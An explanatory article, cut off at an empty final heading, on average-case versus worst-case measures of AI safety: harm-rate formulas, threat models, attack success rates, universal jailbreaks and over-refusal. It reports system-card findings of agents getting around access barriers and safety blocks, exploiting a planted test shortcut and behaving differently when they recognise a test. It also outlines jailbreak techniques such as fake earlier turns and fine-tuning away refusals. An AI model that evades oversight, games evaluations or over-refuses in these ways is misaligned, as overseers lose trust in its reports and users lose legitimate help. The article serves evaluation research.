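# Worst-Case Robustness and Average-Case Behavior as Meanings of AI Safety

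## What do "safe on average" and "safe against an attacker" mean?

Average-case behavior and worst-case robustness are two standards for judging whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model is safe. Average-case behavior is how often the model does harm over a stated distribution of ordinary requests or tasks. Worst-case robustness is how well the model resists the most damaging input that a stated set of attackers could produce. Two people who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree about whether to call it safe if they use different standards.

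Most current research concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer trains such a model on a huge body of text so that it can answer, translate, summarize or continue a user's input, called the prompt. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, describes a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability distribution over possible outputs. The response is usually drawn at random from that distribution, so the same prompt can produce a harmful response on some attempts and not on others.

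A harmful request is a prompt that asks for help with something dangerous or illegal, such as building a weapon. Developers train their models to decline these requests, and a response that declines is a refusal. Refusal training is one of several safeguards, the measures that stop harmful output. Others include filters that screen prompts and responses, and monitoring of accounts for signs of misuse. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers increasingly layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage.

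A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. The attacker might wrap the request in role-play, encode it, or add text that supposedly overrides the model's earlier instructions. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) separate two kinds of test. A safety evaluation sends a hazardous prompt unchanged and records whether the response breaks the rules. A jailbreak evaluation rewrites the same prompt with an attack technique and records whether the system does worse. They say the results measure "related but separate system properties", since two systems with similar scores on the unchanged prompts may differ considerably in how easily an attacker gets past their safeguards.

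Both ideas appear in the field's standard vocabulary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction, and as robust if it behaves safely in a wide range of circumstances, including under deliberate attempts to make it act harmfully. "Unlikely" refers to a probability, so it has no definite meaning until someone specifies who is using the system and for what.

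### The two risks as formulas

Both definitions start from the harm rate on a single input:

$$h(x) = \Pr[\,f(x) \in Y_{\text{bad}}\,]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $f$ is the model, $f(x)$ is its response, and $Y_{\text{bad}}$ is the set of responses that count as harmful. $\Pr$ is the probability over the model's random draws. The harm rate $h(x)$ ranges from 0 (never harmful) to 1 (always harmful).

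Average-case risk is the expected harm rate over a distribution of requests:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f, D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,h(x)\,]$$

The request distribution $D$ assigns a probability to every request the model might receive. The notation $x \sim D$ means that $x$ is drawn at random from $D$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expectation, an average that weights each request by its probability.

Worst-case risk is the largest harm rate over a set of permitted attacks:

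$$R_{\text{worst}}(f, A) = \max_{a \in A}\, h(a)$$

$A$ is the set of all inputs that the attackers under consideration could submit, $a$ is one of those inputs, and $\max$ is the highest harm rate among them. (Where $A$ is infinite, mathematicians write $\sup$, the least upper bound, instead of $\max$.) The inputs are not weighted by probability, so an input that no ordinary user would ever type counts in full if an attacker could submit it.

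In both formulas, a response is either harmful or not. Bengio and colleagues define risk as a combination of the probability and severity of a harm. To measure risk that way, an evaluator can replace the yes-or-no judgment with a severity score and keep the rest of each formula the same.

Suppose that $D$ consists of 10,000 equally likely requests, and that a model always responds harmfully to one of them and never to the other 9,999. Its average-case risk is 1/10,000, or 0.01%. If the harmful request is in $A$, the model's worst-case risk is 100%, because an attacker who can find and choose that request succeeds every time. An attacker who could only draw requests at random from $D$ would need 10,000 tries on average, so the difference between the two risks comes entirely from the attacker's ability to search for and choose a request.

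If a model instead responds harmfully one time in a hundred, whatever the request, its average-case risk is 1%. Its worst-case risk is also 1% against an attacker who gets only one attempt. Compared with the previous example, the average-case risk is a hundred times higher and the worst-case risk is a hundred times lower.

A low worst-case risk guarantees a low average-case risk if attackers can submit everything that ordinary users can, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. A low average-case risk, however, limits the harm rate only for common requests. If the average-case risk is 0.01%, a request that makes up 1% of traffic cannot cause harm more than 1% of the time, because a higher rate would by itself push the average above 0.01%. A request that makes up 0.01% of traffic or less can cause harm every time.

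### Stating D and A

Neither risk is defined until someone states $D$ or $A$, and that choice can affect the measured risk more than the choice of model does. Maple and colleagues report that eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of prompts before any attack. The $D$ for this average was a set of 264 prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazard categories such as violent crime and self-harm. The same models would presumably give unsafe responses far less often over a day's ordinary traffic, most of which is unrelated to these hazards.

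Choosing $A$ is harder. Researchers studying image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, settled on letting the attacker change each pixel by only a small amount, such as 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that no meaningful bound of this kind exists for language models. The pixel limit made sense because it ruled out uninteresting attacks, such as replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. But a harmful response from a language model is harmful whatever the prompt looked like, so researchers almost always let the attacker submit any text, and some also let the attacker retrain the model or remove parts of it. An unlimited $A$ even includes asking the model to repeat a harmful passage that the attacker has already written, which reveals no new weakness. With $A$ that wide, worst-case risk is likely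 to be near 100% for almost any useful model, so it is no longer useful for comparing models.

Researchers therefore fix $A$ through a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, access, knowledge and resources, and what counts as success. A worst-case guarantee holds only within that threat model. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, describe a worst-case robust model as one that "no attack in that threat model can break". Rando and colleagues add that "harmful" has no formal definition, so membership of $Y_{\text{bad}}$ depends on the person or program judging it. This difficulty affects both formulas equally.

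Most practical measures fall somewhere between the pure average and the pure maximum. When Maple and colleagues applied their jailbreaks, the unsafe-response rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The second figure covers hostile inputs, but it is still an average over eleven attack techniques. An attacker who could pick the most effective technique for each prompt would do at least as well and probably better. The attack success rate, a common score in jailbreak research, also mixes the two, because it is the result of an attacker's efforts on each goal, averaged over a list of goals.

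Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that evaluators also typically limit attackers to one attempt or a few, which understates the risk from attackers who keep trying. According to Chen and colleagues, a test with a very strong attacker, one with full knowledge of the model and its defenses, can make the model look more robust than it is in the true worst case, because the attacker may miss an input that would succeed. The same test will tend to make the model look less robust than it is against attackers with less knowledge, who should do no better.

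### Origins in image recognition

The distinction entered modern AI research through work on images, a decade before chatbots were widely used. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that neural networks classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong answer. They found one for every picture they tried, usually too slight for a person to notice, and named the altered pictures "adversarial examples".

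One of the paper's comparisons shows the gap between average and worst case. Random noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, but changes about a sixteenth as large, chosen by the search, brought accuracy to zero. The paper describes the failures as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a picture rarely hits. An ordinary test set usually misses them for the same reason that a random sample of a few hundred requests would probably miss the one bad request in 10,000.

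Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described these alterations as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" and trained a network on them, which reduced its error rate. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then put attack and defense into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

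Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ is its correct label, $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, $\delta$ is a change to the pixels, and $S$ is the set of permitted changes. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change that gives the highest loss on a picture. In the outer minimum, the developer adjusts the parameters to make that loss, averaged over pictures, as small as possible. Min-max training alternates between the two, attacking each batch of pictures and then training on the result. The quantity being minimized is therefore a hybrid, an average over $D$ of the worst case around each picture.

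Mądry and colleagues insisted on specifying $S$ before building any defense. Earlier defenses had targeted particular known attacks, and nobody could say which others they would stop. Mądry and colleagues' best networks were still more than 89% accurate on handwritten digits under the strongest attacks they tested, but only 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. Those figures are from 2017, but progress since then has been slow. Rando and colleagues still consider robustness to small changes in images a largely unsolved problem, and they regard it as a toy version of the problem that language models pose.

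In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether an "aligned" chatbot, meaning one trained to be helpful and harmless, stays that way when a user constructs the worst possible input. They used the best automated text attacks of the time, which could change up to 30 tokens, to try to make models output specific toxic words. The stronger attack succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, an old model with no safety training, and at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, which had some.

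Carlini and colleagues showed that the low success rate of text attacks on Vicuna was no evidence that safety training had made it robust. They built test cases in which brute-force search had already established that a harmful input existed, and the attacks failed to find it there too. Models that accept images as well as text were easy to break, because an attacker can adjust pixels, unlike words, in tiny steps. They conjectured that better text attacks would also break text-only models. Chen and colleagues cite work from the same year in which attackers did this by appending computer-optimized strings to their requests.

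### The intuitive case for each definition

An average harm rate is useful because it tracks the harm people actually suffer. Multiplied by the number of requests, it gives the expected number of harmful responses, and it doesn't count failures that nobody triggers. Preparing for the worst can also make a model less useful. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that a few rare inputs account for most of the accuracy that image classifiers lose under min-max training. They propose counting a picture as a failure only when more than a chosen fraction of the permitted changes cause an error, so that a developer can ignore, say, the worst 1%. In chatbots, the drawback of caution is over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have a perfect worst-case score. Maple and colleagues therefore recommend reading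 safety scores next to capability scores, since a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe".

Attackers, however, search for a request that causes a failure rather than drawing requests from $D$, and once they find one they can reuse it. An average also stops being valid when usage changes, while a worst-case guarantee holds for any mix of inputs within $A$. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) gives this as a main attraction of such guarantees throughout computer science, since users need not work out which inputs matter for their application. Carlini and colleagues note that the worst case can be worth studying even without an attacker. For example, designers of a self-driving car want to know how it behaves in extreme situations. They also report that some alignment researchers believe sufficiently advanced models could threaten human existence. If that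 is right, even one successful attack would be devastating, and a failure rate of one in 10,000 would not be reassuring. How strongly this argument applies to a given model depends on how much damage a single failure could do.

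## How is a model's typical behavior measured?

Evaluators estimate average-case risk from a sample, because the request distribution $D$ contains far more requests than anyone could test. They collect requests, record the model's responses, have a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decide which responses are harmful, and report the share that are harmful. Some evaluators write the requests, some take them from real users, and some build tasks for a model to carry out. Developers publish many of the results in system cards, the safety documents they release alongside new models.

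### Plain harmful requests

The simplest method is a safety evaluation, in which evaluators send the model harmful requests without disguising them. They divide the developer's rules into categories, such as weapons and fraud, and write forbidden requests for each. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls the resulting score the harmless response rate. In 2025 it reported a rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for the earlier Opus 4.

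That difference of 1.5 percentage points means the share of harmful responses fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%. When success rates are near 100%, failure rates are easier to compare, but they are harder to measure because so few failures occur. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 harmful requests and score 99.5% and 99.7%. The difference is five failures against three, which could easily be chance. Each model would have to answer about 7,700 requests before a gap of that size exceeded the usual 95% margin of error. A judge that misclassifies one response in 200 would also add errors as large as the failure rates.

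According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company replaced its standard tests with harder ones, called Production Benchmarks, because the old tests were saturated, meaning that nearly every model scored close to the maximum. OpenAI built the new tests from real conversations in which its existing models had not yet responded well. The score is the share of cases in which neither the model's response nor its actions break OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did as well as or better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in every category.

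Harder tests show differences between models again, but their scores no longer estimate how often users see a harmful response. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A test set collected from older models' failures also favors a newer model with different weaknesses. OpenAI advises against comparing scores across system cards because its policies, judges and test sets change over time.

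An overall score can also hide a large failure in one category. If a test has twelve equally weighted categories, a drop from 95% to 75% in one lowers the overall score by less than two points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model had a slightly lower harmless response rate than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

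A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on these tests, so evaluators also measure over-refusal. For each forbidden topic, they write legitimate requests that use similar vocabulary and count how many the model refuses. Examples include a nurse asking about a fatal drug dose and a programmer asking about killing a process.

The two rates are most informative together because a developer can lower the harm rate by making the model more cautious, which usually raises over-refusal. Making the model better at telling the two kinds of request apart can improve both rates. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra does better on both than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. The company checked for needless or judgmental caveats as well as outright refusals.

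Anthropic's results are more mixed. When Anthropic tested cybersecurity tasks in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also declined more harmless ones. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security work (work that could serve attack or defense) more often than the other models Anthropic compared as agents, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Both models seem to have changed in how cautious they are more than in how well they tell malicious requests from harmless ones.

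Over-refusal scores for the model alone also leave out harmless requests that a separate filter blocks, so users can encounter more refusals than those scores count. Anthropic expected the filters on Claude Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some benign or borderline uses because it had chosen a wide safety margin for cybersecurity.

### Samples of real traffic

An evaluator can estimate what users experience by drawing conversations at random from a product's logs, removing identifying details and having a judge label the responses. This is the closest practical approximation to sampling from $D$. The main difficulty is that harmful responses are rare, so the judge's false alarms can outnumber them. If one response in 10,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, then a million responses produce about 100 correct flags and 1,000 false ones. A careful evaluator has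 people check a sample of the flags and uses the results to correct the estimate.

Logs also come only from models already in use, but developers want to know how a model behaves before they release it. OpenAI therefore simulated the deployment of GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. A judge read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and labeled misaligned behavior, such as using privileged access without clear approval. Astra received about 53% fewer flags at the higher severity levels than GPT-5.6 Sol on matched tasks, and OpenAI describes the overall prevalence of misaligned behavior as very low. Because employees' coding work differs from what customers do, OpenAI treats the result more as evidence about internal risk than as a measure of safety for outside users.

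### Ordinary agent tasks

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as sending messages or editing files, so the judge has to examine what it did as well as what it wrote. Evaluators build a simulated workplace, give the agent a legitimate task and record any harm it causes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a similar automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 achieved the best scores of any model so far and was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse.

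OpenAI published more detailed figures from tests that placed models in realistic email, browsing, sales and project-management software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that made mistakes likely. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction telling the model when to ask the user for approval. Users get the policy by default.

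| Share of tasks with a harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

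The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but made little difference to Astra's, so the gap between the models is much smaller in the versions users receive. The rates also depend a lot on the task. In a test of how agents respond to barriers such as access-denied errors, Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. In another test, where a second model had just blocked an action as unsafe, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. Each rate is an average over its own $D$, not the model's general failure rate.

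### What a clean result proves

Suppose that a model passes all of $n$ tests. Let $p$ be its true failure rate over $D$. If the tests are independent random draws from $D$, the probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, so

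$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When a model gives no harmful responses in $n$ tests, statisticians use the rule of three to bound its true rate of harmful responses. If that rate were higher than $3/n$, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. After 10,000 clean tests, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 harmful responses over 100 million requests from the same distribution. To bring the bound down to one in a million, an evaluator would need three million clean tests.

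Small test sets leave much more uncertainty about the failure rate. The MLCommons benchmark described earlier has 24 prompts for each hazard. A model that passed all 24 could still have a failure rate of almost 12% on that hazard.

The rule assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to $6/n$. The rule also assumes that the test results are independent, which they often aren't. An evaluator might produce 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 basic requests 100 times each. If the model treats all versions of a request alike, the test provides only 100 independent results, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%.

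Even a correct bound applies only to the distribution that the evaluator sampled. OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted a shortcut in the test software. A well-behaved model should leave the shortcut alone. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. More runs would tighten the bound for these exercises but provide little evidence about other kinds of work.

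### How the request distribution changes the answer

An evaluator can write average-case risk as a weighted sum over types of request:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \sum_c w_c\, r_c$$

Here $w_c$ is the share of requests that belong to type $c$, and $r_c$ is the harm rate within that type. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 0.1% of English requests and 2% of requests in other languages. An English-only test would give 0.1%. If a fifth of requests are in other languages, the true average is 0.48%, almost five times as high.

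Many tests consist of one request and one response, but harmful intent may become clear only over several messages. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 in longer conversations showed changes that its single-request tests did not. The model's behavior had improved on biological weapons but worsened on surveillance and influence operations (covert attempts to sway public opinion).

Counting violations per message can also make long conversations look safer than they are. In its tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI has a simulated user converse with the model and reports the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. If each message independently had a 1% chance of violating policy, 26% of conversations with 30 model messages would contain at least one violation. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the true share lower, but the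 per-message score alone isn't enough to calculate how much lower.

The tested system may also differ from the one people use. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where standing instructions include safety guidance, than through its programming interface without those instructions. Differences can be far larger when evaluators switch off filters. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent test of requests about evading biological screening. An early variant of OpenAI's model rarely refused with the separate biological filters off, but every variant with full production safeguards refused every request. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the filters. Testing the full system is the better guide to what users would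 receive, while testing the model alone shows what would happen if the filters failed.

### Models that recognize a test

A sample can match real traffic in language, length and subject and still mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Let $q$ be the share of test cases in which it does so, $r_T$ its harm rate in those cases, and $r_D$ its harm rate otherwise. The measured rate is then

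$$R_{\text{measured}} = q\,r_T + (1-q)\,r_D$$

If a model recognizes 80% of its tests as tests and behaves perfectly in them, but does harm in 1% of the others, the measured rate of harm is 0.2%. In real use, where there are no tests to recognize, the rate would be 1%. A larger sample of tests would not correct this fivefold underestimate.

OpenAI looks for this problem in the chain of thought. It calls reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model "verbalized metagaming", and acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test's meaning "oversight gaming". Only oversight gaming directly distorts a score. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra, while most of its alignment results were similar. Mowshowitz expects tests to become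 more misleading over time, and therefore reads similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened.

A model that recognizes tests more often does not necessarily behave worse when it sees no test. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions in its written reasoning can miss cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its safety case that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Simulations built from real tasks should help because they give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

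### What the average leaves out

The main argument for measuring typical behavior is that it reflects what most users experience. An unauthorized purchase harms a user whether or not an attacker was involved. A random sample can also estimate the average with a known margin of error, which it can't do for the worst case.

An average gives almost no weight to rare, deliberate misuse. Suppose one request in 100,000 seeks serious help with a weapon. A model that fulfilled them all would have an average-case risk only 0.001 percentage points higher than an otherwise identical model that refused them all. A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain no such request about 90% of the time, so the two models would usually get the same score.

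Evaluators can give severe harms more weight, but the result then depends on requests that a random sample will probably miss. Developers solve this by testing those requests separately. These tests still measure the response to a plainly worded request, and someone determined to get an answer can reword the request after the first refusal.

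## What has to be specified about the attacker?

When an evaluator lets an attacker reword a refused request, the result depends on what else the evaluator allows. The attacker might have one attempt or thousands, a chat window or a copy of the model, and might need a single answer or a complete plan. Evaluators usually report the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved. A goal is a harmful request that the attacker wants the model to fulfill, such as one for a phishing website. An ASR of 20% does not by itself show whether the attacker was a hobbyist who typed each request once or a team with a year's computing budget.

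### The parts of a threat model

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial is an estimate for the wider population of patients. That probability has no definite value until someone writes down a threat model, which they define as three components:

$$\mathcal{M} = (s,\ \mathcal{D},\ \mathcal{C})$$

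The success criterion $s$ takes a response and the harmful request behind it, and returns 1 if the attacker has succeeded and 0 if not. The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ assigns a probability to each harmful request the attacker might make. It covers only harmful requests, unlike the distribution $D$ of ordinary requests that defines average-case risk. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover everything else that shapes the attack, including the attacker's constraints, resources and information.

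Evaluators can rarely use $s$ or $\mathcal{D}$ directly. Where a developer's policy defines what is forbidden, $s$ is the verdict an expert would reach by applying that policy to each response, but experts cannot read hundreds of thousands of responses. Evaluators therefore use a judge $J$ in place of $s$ and a finite list of prompts in place of $\mathcal{D}$. Both substitutions introduce errors, since judges misclassify some responses and some published lists contain harmless requests.

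A precise criterion can still be useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as unsafe whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". A program could apply that rule without error, but the score would have nothing to do with safety.

Researchers also need to justify the goal distribution. If $\mathcal{D}$ consists of the harmful requests that real users send to a product, the score measures how often the product complies with them in practice. If the researchers wrote the requests themselves, the score depends partly on how difficult they happened to make them.

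### What the attacker can see and change

An attacker with the least access types into a chat window and sees only the responses. A programming interface (API) often gives more control. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the nonprofit FAR.AI, lists five parts of the input that an attacker can manipulate: the standing instructions, the earlier conversation, the main request, the tools and their results, and any follow-up messages. An attacker who can write the earlier conversation can, for example, insert invented turns in which the model has already complied.

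Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models and tries to break their safeguards, warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that fine-tuning access may create weaknesses that are hard to fix.

An attacker who has the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behavior, has the most control. They can retrain the model to stop refusing, or calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely. The weights of a different model can also help, because the attacker can develop a prompt on that model and then use it on the target, which is called a transfer attack. An evaluator therefore has to state both the target and the models the attacker could practice on.

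Attackers' resources vary just as widely. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before and around the release of GPT-5.6. Few outside attackers could match that search, which represents a much stronger attacker than a person working by hand.

The conditions should also state whether the attacker learns from failure. Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks, which are prepared in advance and not revised after seeing the target's responses. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (Franco, 2026) used both static attacks and adaptive ones, which revise their prompts as they go, on 7,826 harmful requests. Static disguises almost never worked, but the strongest adaptive search succeeded on about 11% of requests to Opus 4.8. Testing only the static disguises would have made Opus 4.8 look nearly unbreakable.

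### The model or the product

A score for the model alone leaves out the filters and account monitoring that protect the deployed product. For example, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate for the product could be lower than the remaining 8.5%, because a filter might block some of those responses and OpenAI might close the attacker's account.

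Whether an attack succeeds can depend on the account it comes from. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The same prompt could therefore succeed from a new account and fail from a flagged one, so an evaluator who tests only from unflagged accounts measures how likely an attack is to succeed before the attacker is flagged.

Developers also release one model in several forms. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public while trusted organizations had private access to Claude Mythos, the version without safeguards. A jailbreak score for one would be weak evidence about the other, even though the underlying model is the same.

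Every test has a system boundary, which separates the target from whatever the attacker controls. If a model runs on the developer's servers, the filters and account checks are inside the boundary. If the model is open-weight, the attacker can run it on a private computer, where external filters operate only if the attacker installs them. Testing an open-weight model with its recommended filter switched on is informative about a company that uses the filter to protect its customers, but it has almost no bearing on attacks by someone who has downloaded the weights.

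Refusal training changes the weights themselves, but it offers little more protection. AISI reports that basic techniques can remove it cheaply, and that a developer cannot repair a weakness in copies that other people already hold. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies (2025) said that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, might be a more durable defense. AISI has seen early evidence that this can work, but says it is unclear how precise or effective it would be in practice.

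### Which harms count, and how much help

The choice of harms can matter as much as the choice of model. Davies reported that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. AISI attributes such gaps partly to filters that developers build for a single category. It also suggests that categories with few legitimate uses are easier to defend, because a developer can block them without turning away many honest users. An ASR averaged over all harms would hide this difference and would change if the evaluator added more biology questions.

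Writing a good list of goals takes considerable work. Timm and colleagues used 360 goals across five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half are technical requests that are harmful whatever the asker's intention, and half are less technical requests with an obviously harmful purpose. For the technical half, they avoided requests that become innocent without their stated motive, such as a question about getting a gun in order to shoot a crowd. Two outside experts rated each technical goal and disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial and educational ones.

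An evaluator must also decide how much help counts as success. A model that agrees to help but gives only general advice gives the attacker little. Timm and colleagues counted a response as a success only if three automated checks found that it complied, addressed the attacker's actual goal, and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist written for that goal. They did not directly check whether the details were correct or would help someone in practice.

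A stricter criterion would require the attacker to complete a whole task. Building a weapon or breaking into a network takes many steps, and an attacker may need useful answers at each one. If a task needs ten answers and a jailbreak works on 90% of requests, the attacker gets all ten on the first try only 35% of the time, assuming that the successes are independent:

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

The true figure could be higher, because an attacker can retry a failed step or find that piece of information elsewhere. It could also be zero if the model reliably refuses one step the attacker cannot do without.

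### What makes a jailbreak universal

A jailbreak that works on one request may fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is reusable, so the attacker has to find it only once. Evaluators agree on this general idea but differ on how widely a jailbreak must work, and how good the answers must be, for it to count as universal.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a universal jailbreak as a "reusable key" that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The full report by Timm and colleagues gives the threshold as "more than 75%" in one place and "at least 75%" in another. Each domain has 72 goals, so the jailbreak must succeed on at least 55 under the first wording and at least 54 under the second. It needs to meet the threshold in only one of the five domains.

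AISI applies the term to attacks that work across "a range of malicious requests" for a given model, without setting a percentage. It says those it has found reliably extract forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Davies, who works at AISI, emphasizes harmful processes that take many interactions with the model, rather than getting it to say something toxic once.

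A jailbreak can meet one of these definitions and not the other. A jailbreak that gives accurate answers to 70% of a domain's requests might well count for AISI but would miss FAR.AI's 75% threshold. One that produces detailed but wrong instructions for 80% of requests could pass FAR.AI's checks, yet it would not give the near-unprotected accuracy that AISI describes. A jailbreak that only just meets the 75% threshold would also be unreliable for long tasks because, under the same assumption of independence, it would deliver ten answers in a row about 6% of the time.

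Some jailbreaks would count as broad under almost any definition. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's experts found one that got GPT-5.5 to produce prohibited content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. It also worked when the model was acting as an agent over several turns.

### An average of best results

The name "attack success rate" suggests the share of attacks that succeed, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that it is really the share of goals. An evaluator typically makes several attempts at each goal and counts the goal as achieved if any attempt works. For $n$ goals and $K$ attempts at each, the calculation is

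$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{k=1,\dots,K} J(R_{i,k};\,P_i)$$

Here $P_i$ is the $i$-th goal, $R_{i,k}$ is the response to the $k$-th attempt at it, and $J$ is 1 if the judge counts that response as a success and 0 otherwise. The maximum is 1 if at least one attempt worked, and the sum averages these maxima over the goals.

Suppose an evaluator tries three fixed attack templates on four goals:

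| | Template A | Template B | Template C | Any template |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Goal 1 | success | failure | failure | success |
| Goal 2 | success | success | failure | success |
| Goal 3 | failure | failure | success | success |
| Goal 4 | failure | failure | failure | failure |
| Share of goals achieved | 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% |

Four of the twelve attempts (33%) succeeded. The best single template achieved 50% of the goals. An attacker who can switch templates achieves 75%, which is the ASR in the formula. Worst-case risk depends only on the most damaging input, so it would be 100% if any one of the four successful combinations of template and goal worked every time.

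Chouldechova and colleagues call the 75% figure a "Top 1" score and the 50% figure a "Best 1" score, although other researchers use these names inconsistently. To compute the Top 1 score, the evaluator picks the best template for each goal and then averages the results over all goals. To compute the Best 1 score, the evaluator averages each template's results over all goals and then takes the highest average. The Best 1 score measures how universal the best template is. It can never exceed the Top 1 score, because every goal achieved with that template also counts as achieved in the Top 1 score.

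A Best 1 score also depends on which goals the evaluator used to choose the template. Template A may have scored 50% partly because it happened to suit these four goals. The evaluator can check this by testing the template on other goals, where it will often score lower.

An ASR therefore combines a maximum over attempts with an average over goals, much as the min-max objective for image classifiers combines a maximum over perturbations with an average over images. The maximum makes the ASR higher than the success rate of a typical attempt. The ASR can still be far below the worst case, because the attacker tries only some of the permitted inputs and because easy goals are averaged with difficult ones. If 1 goal in 100 is how to make a nerve agent and the model always gives the answer, that failure adds one percentage point to the ASR.

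### One model, four scores

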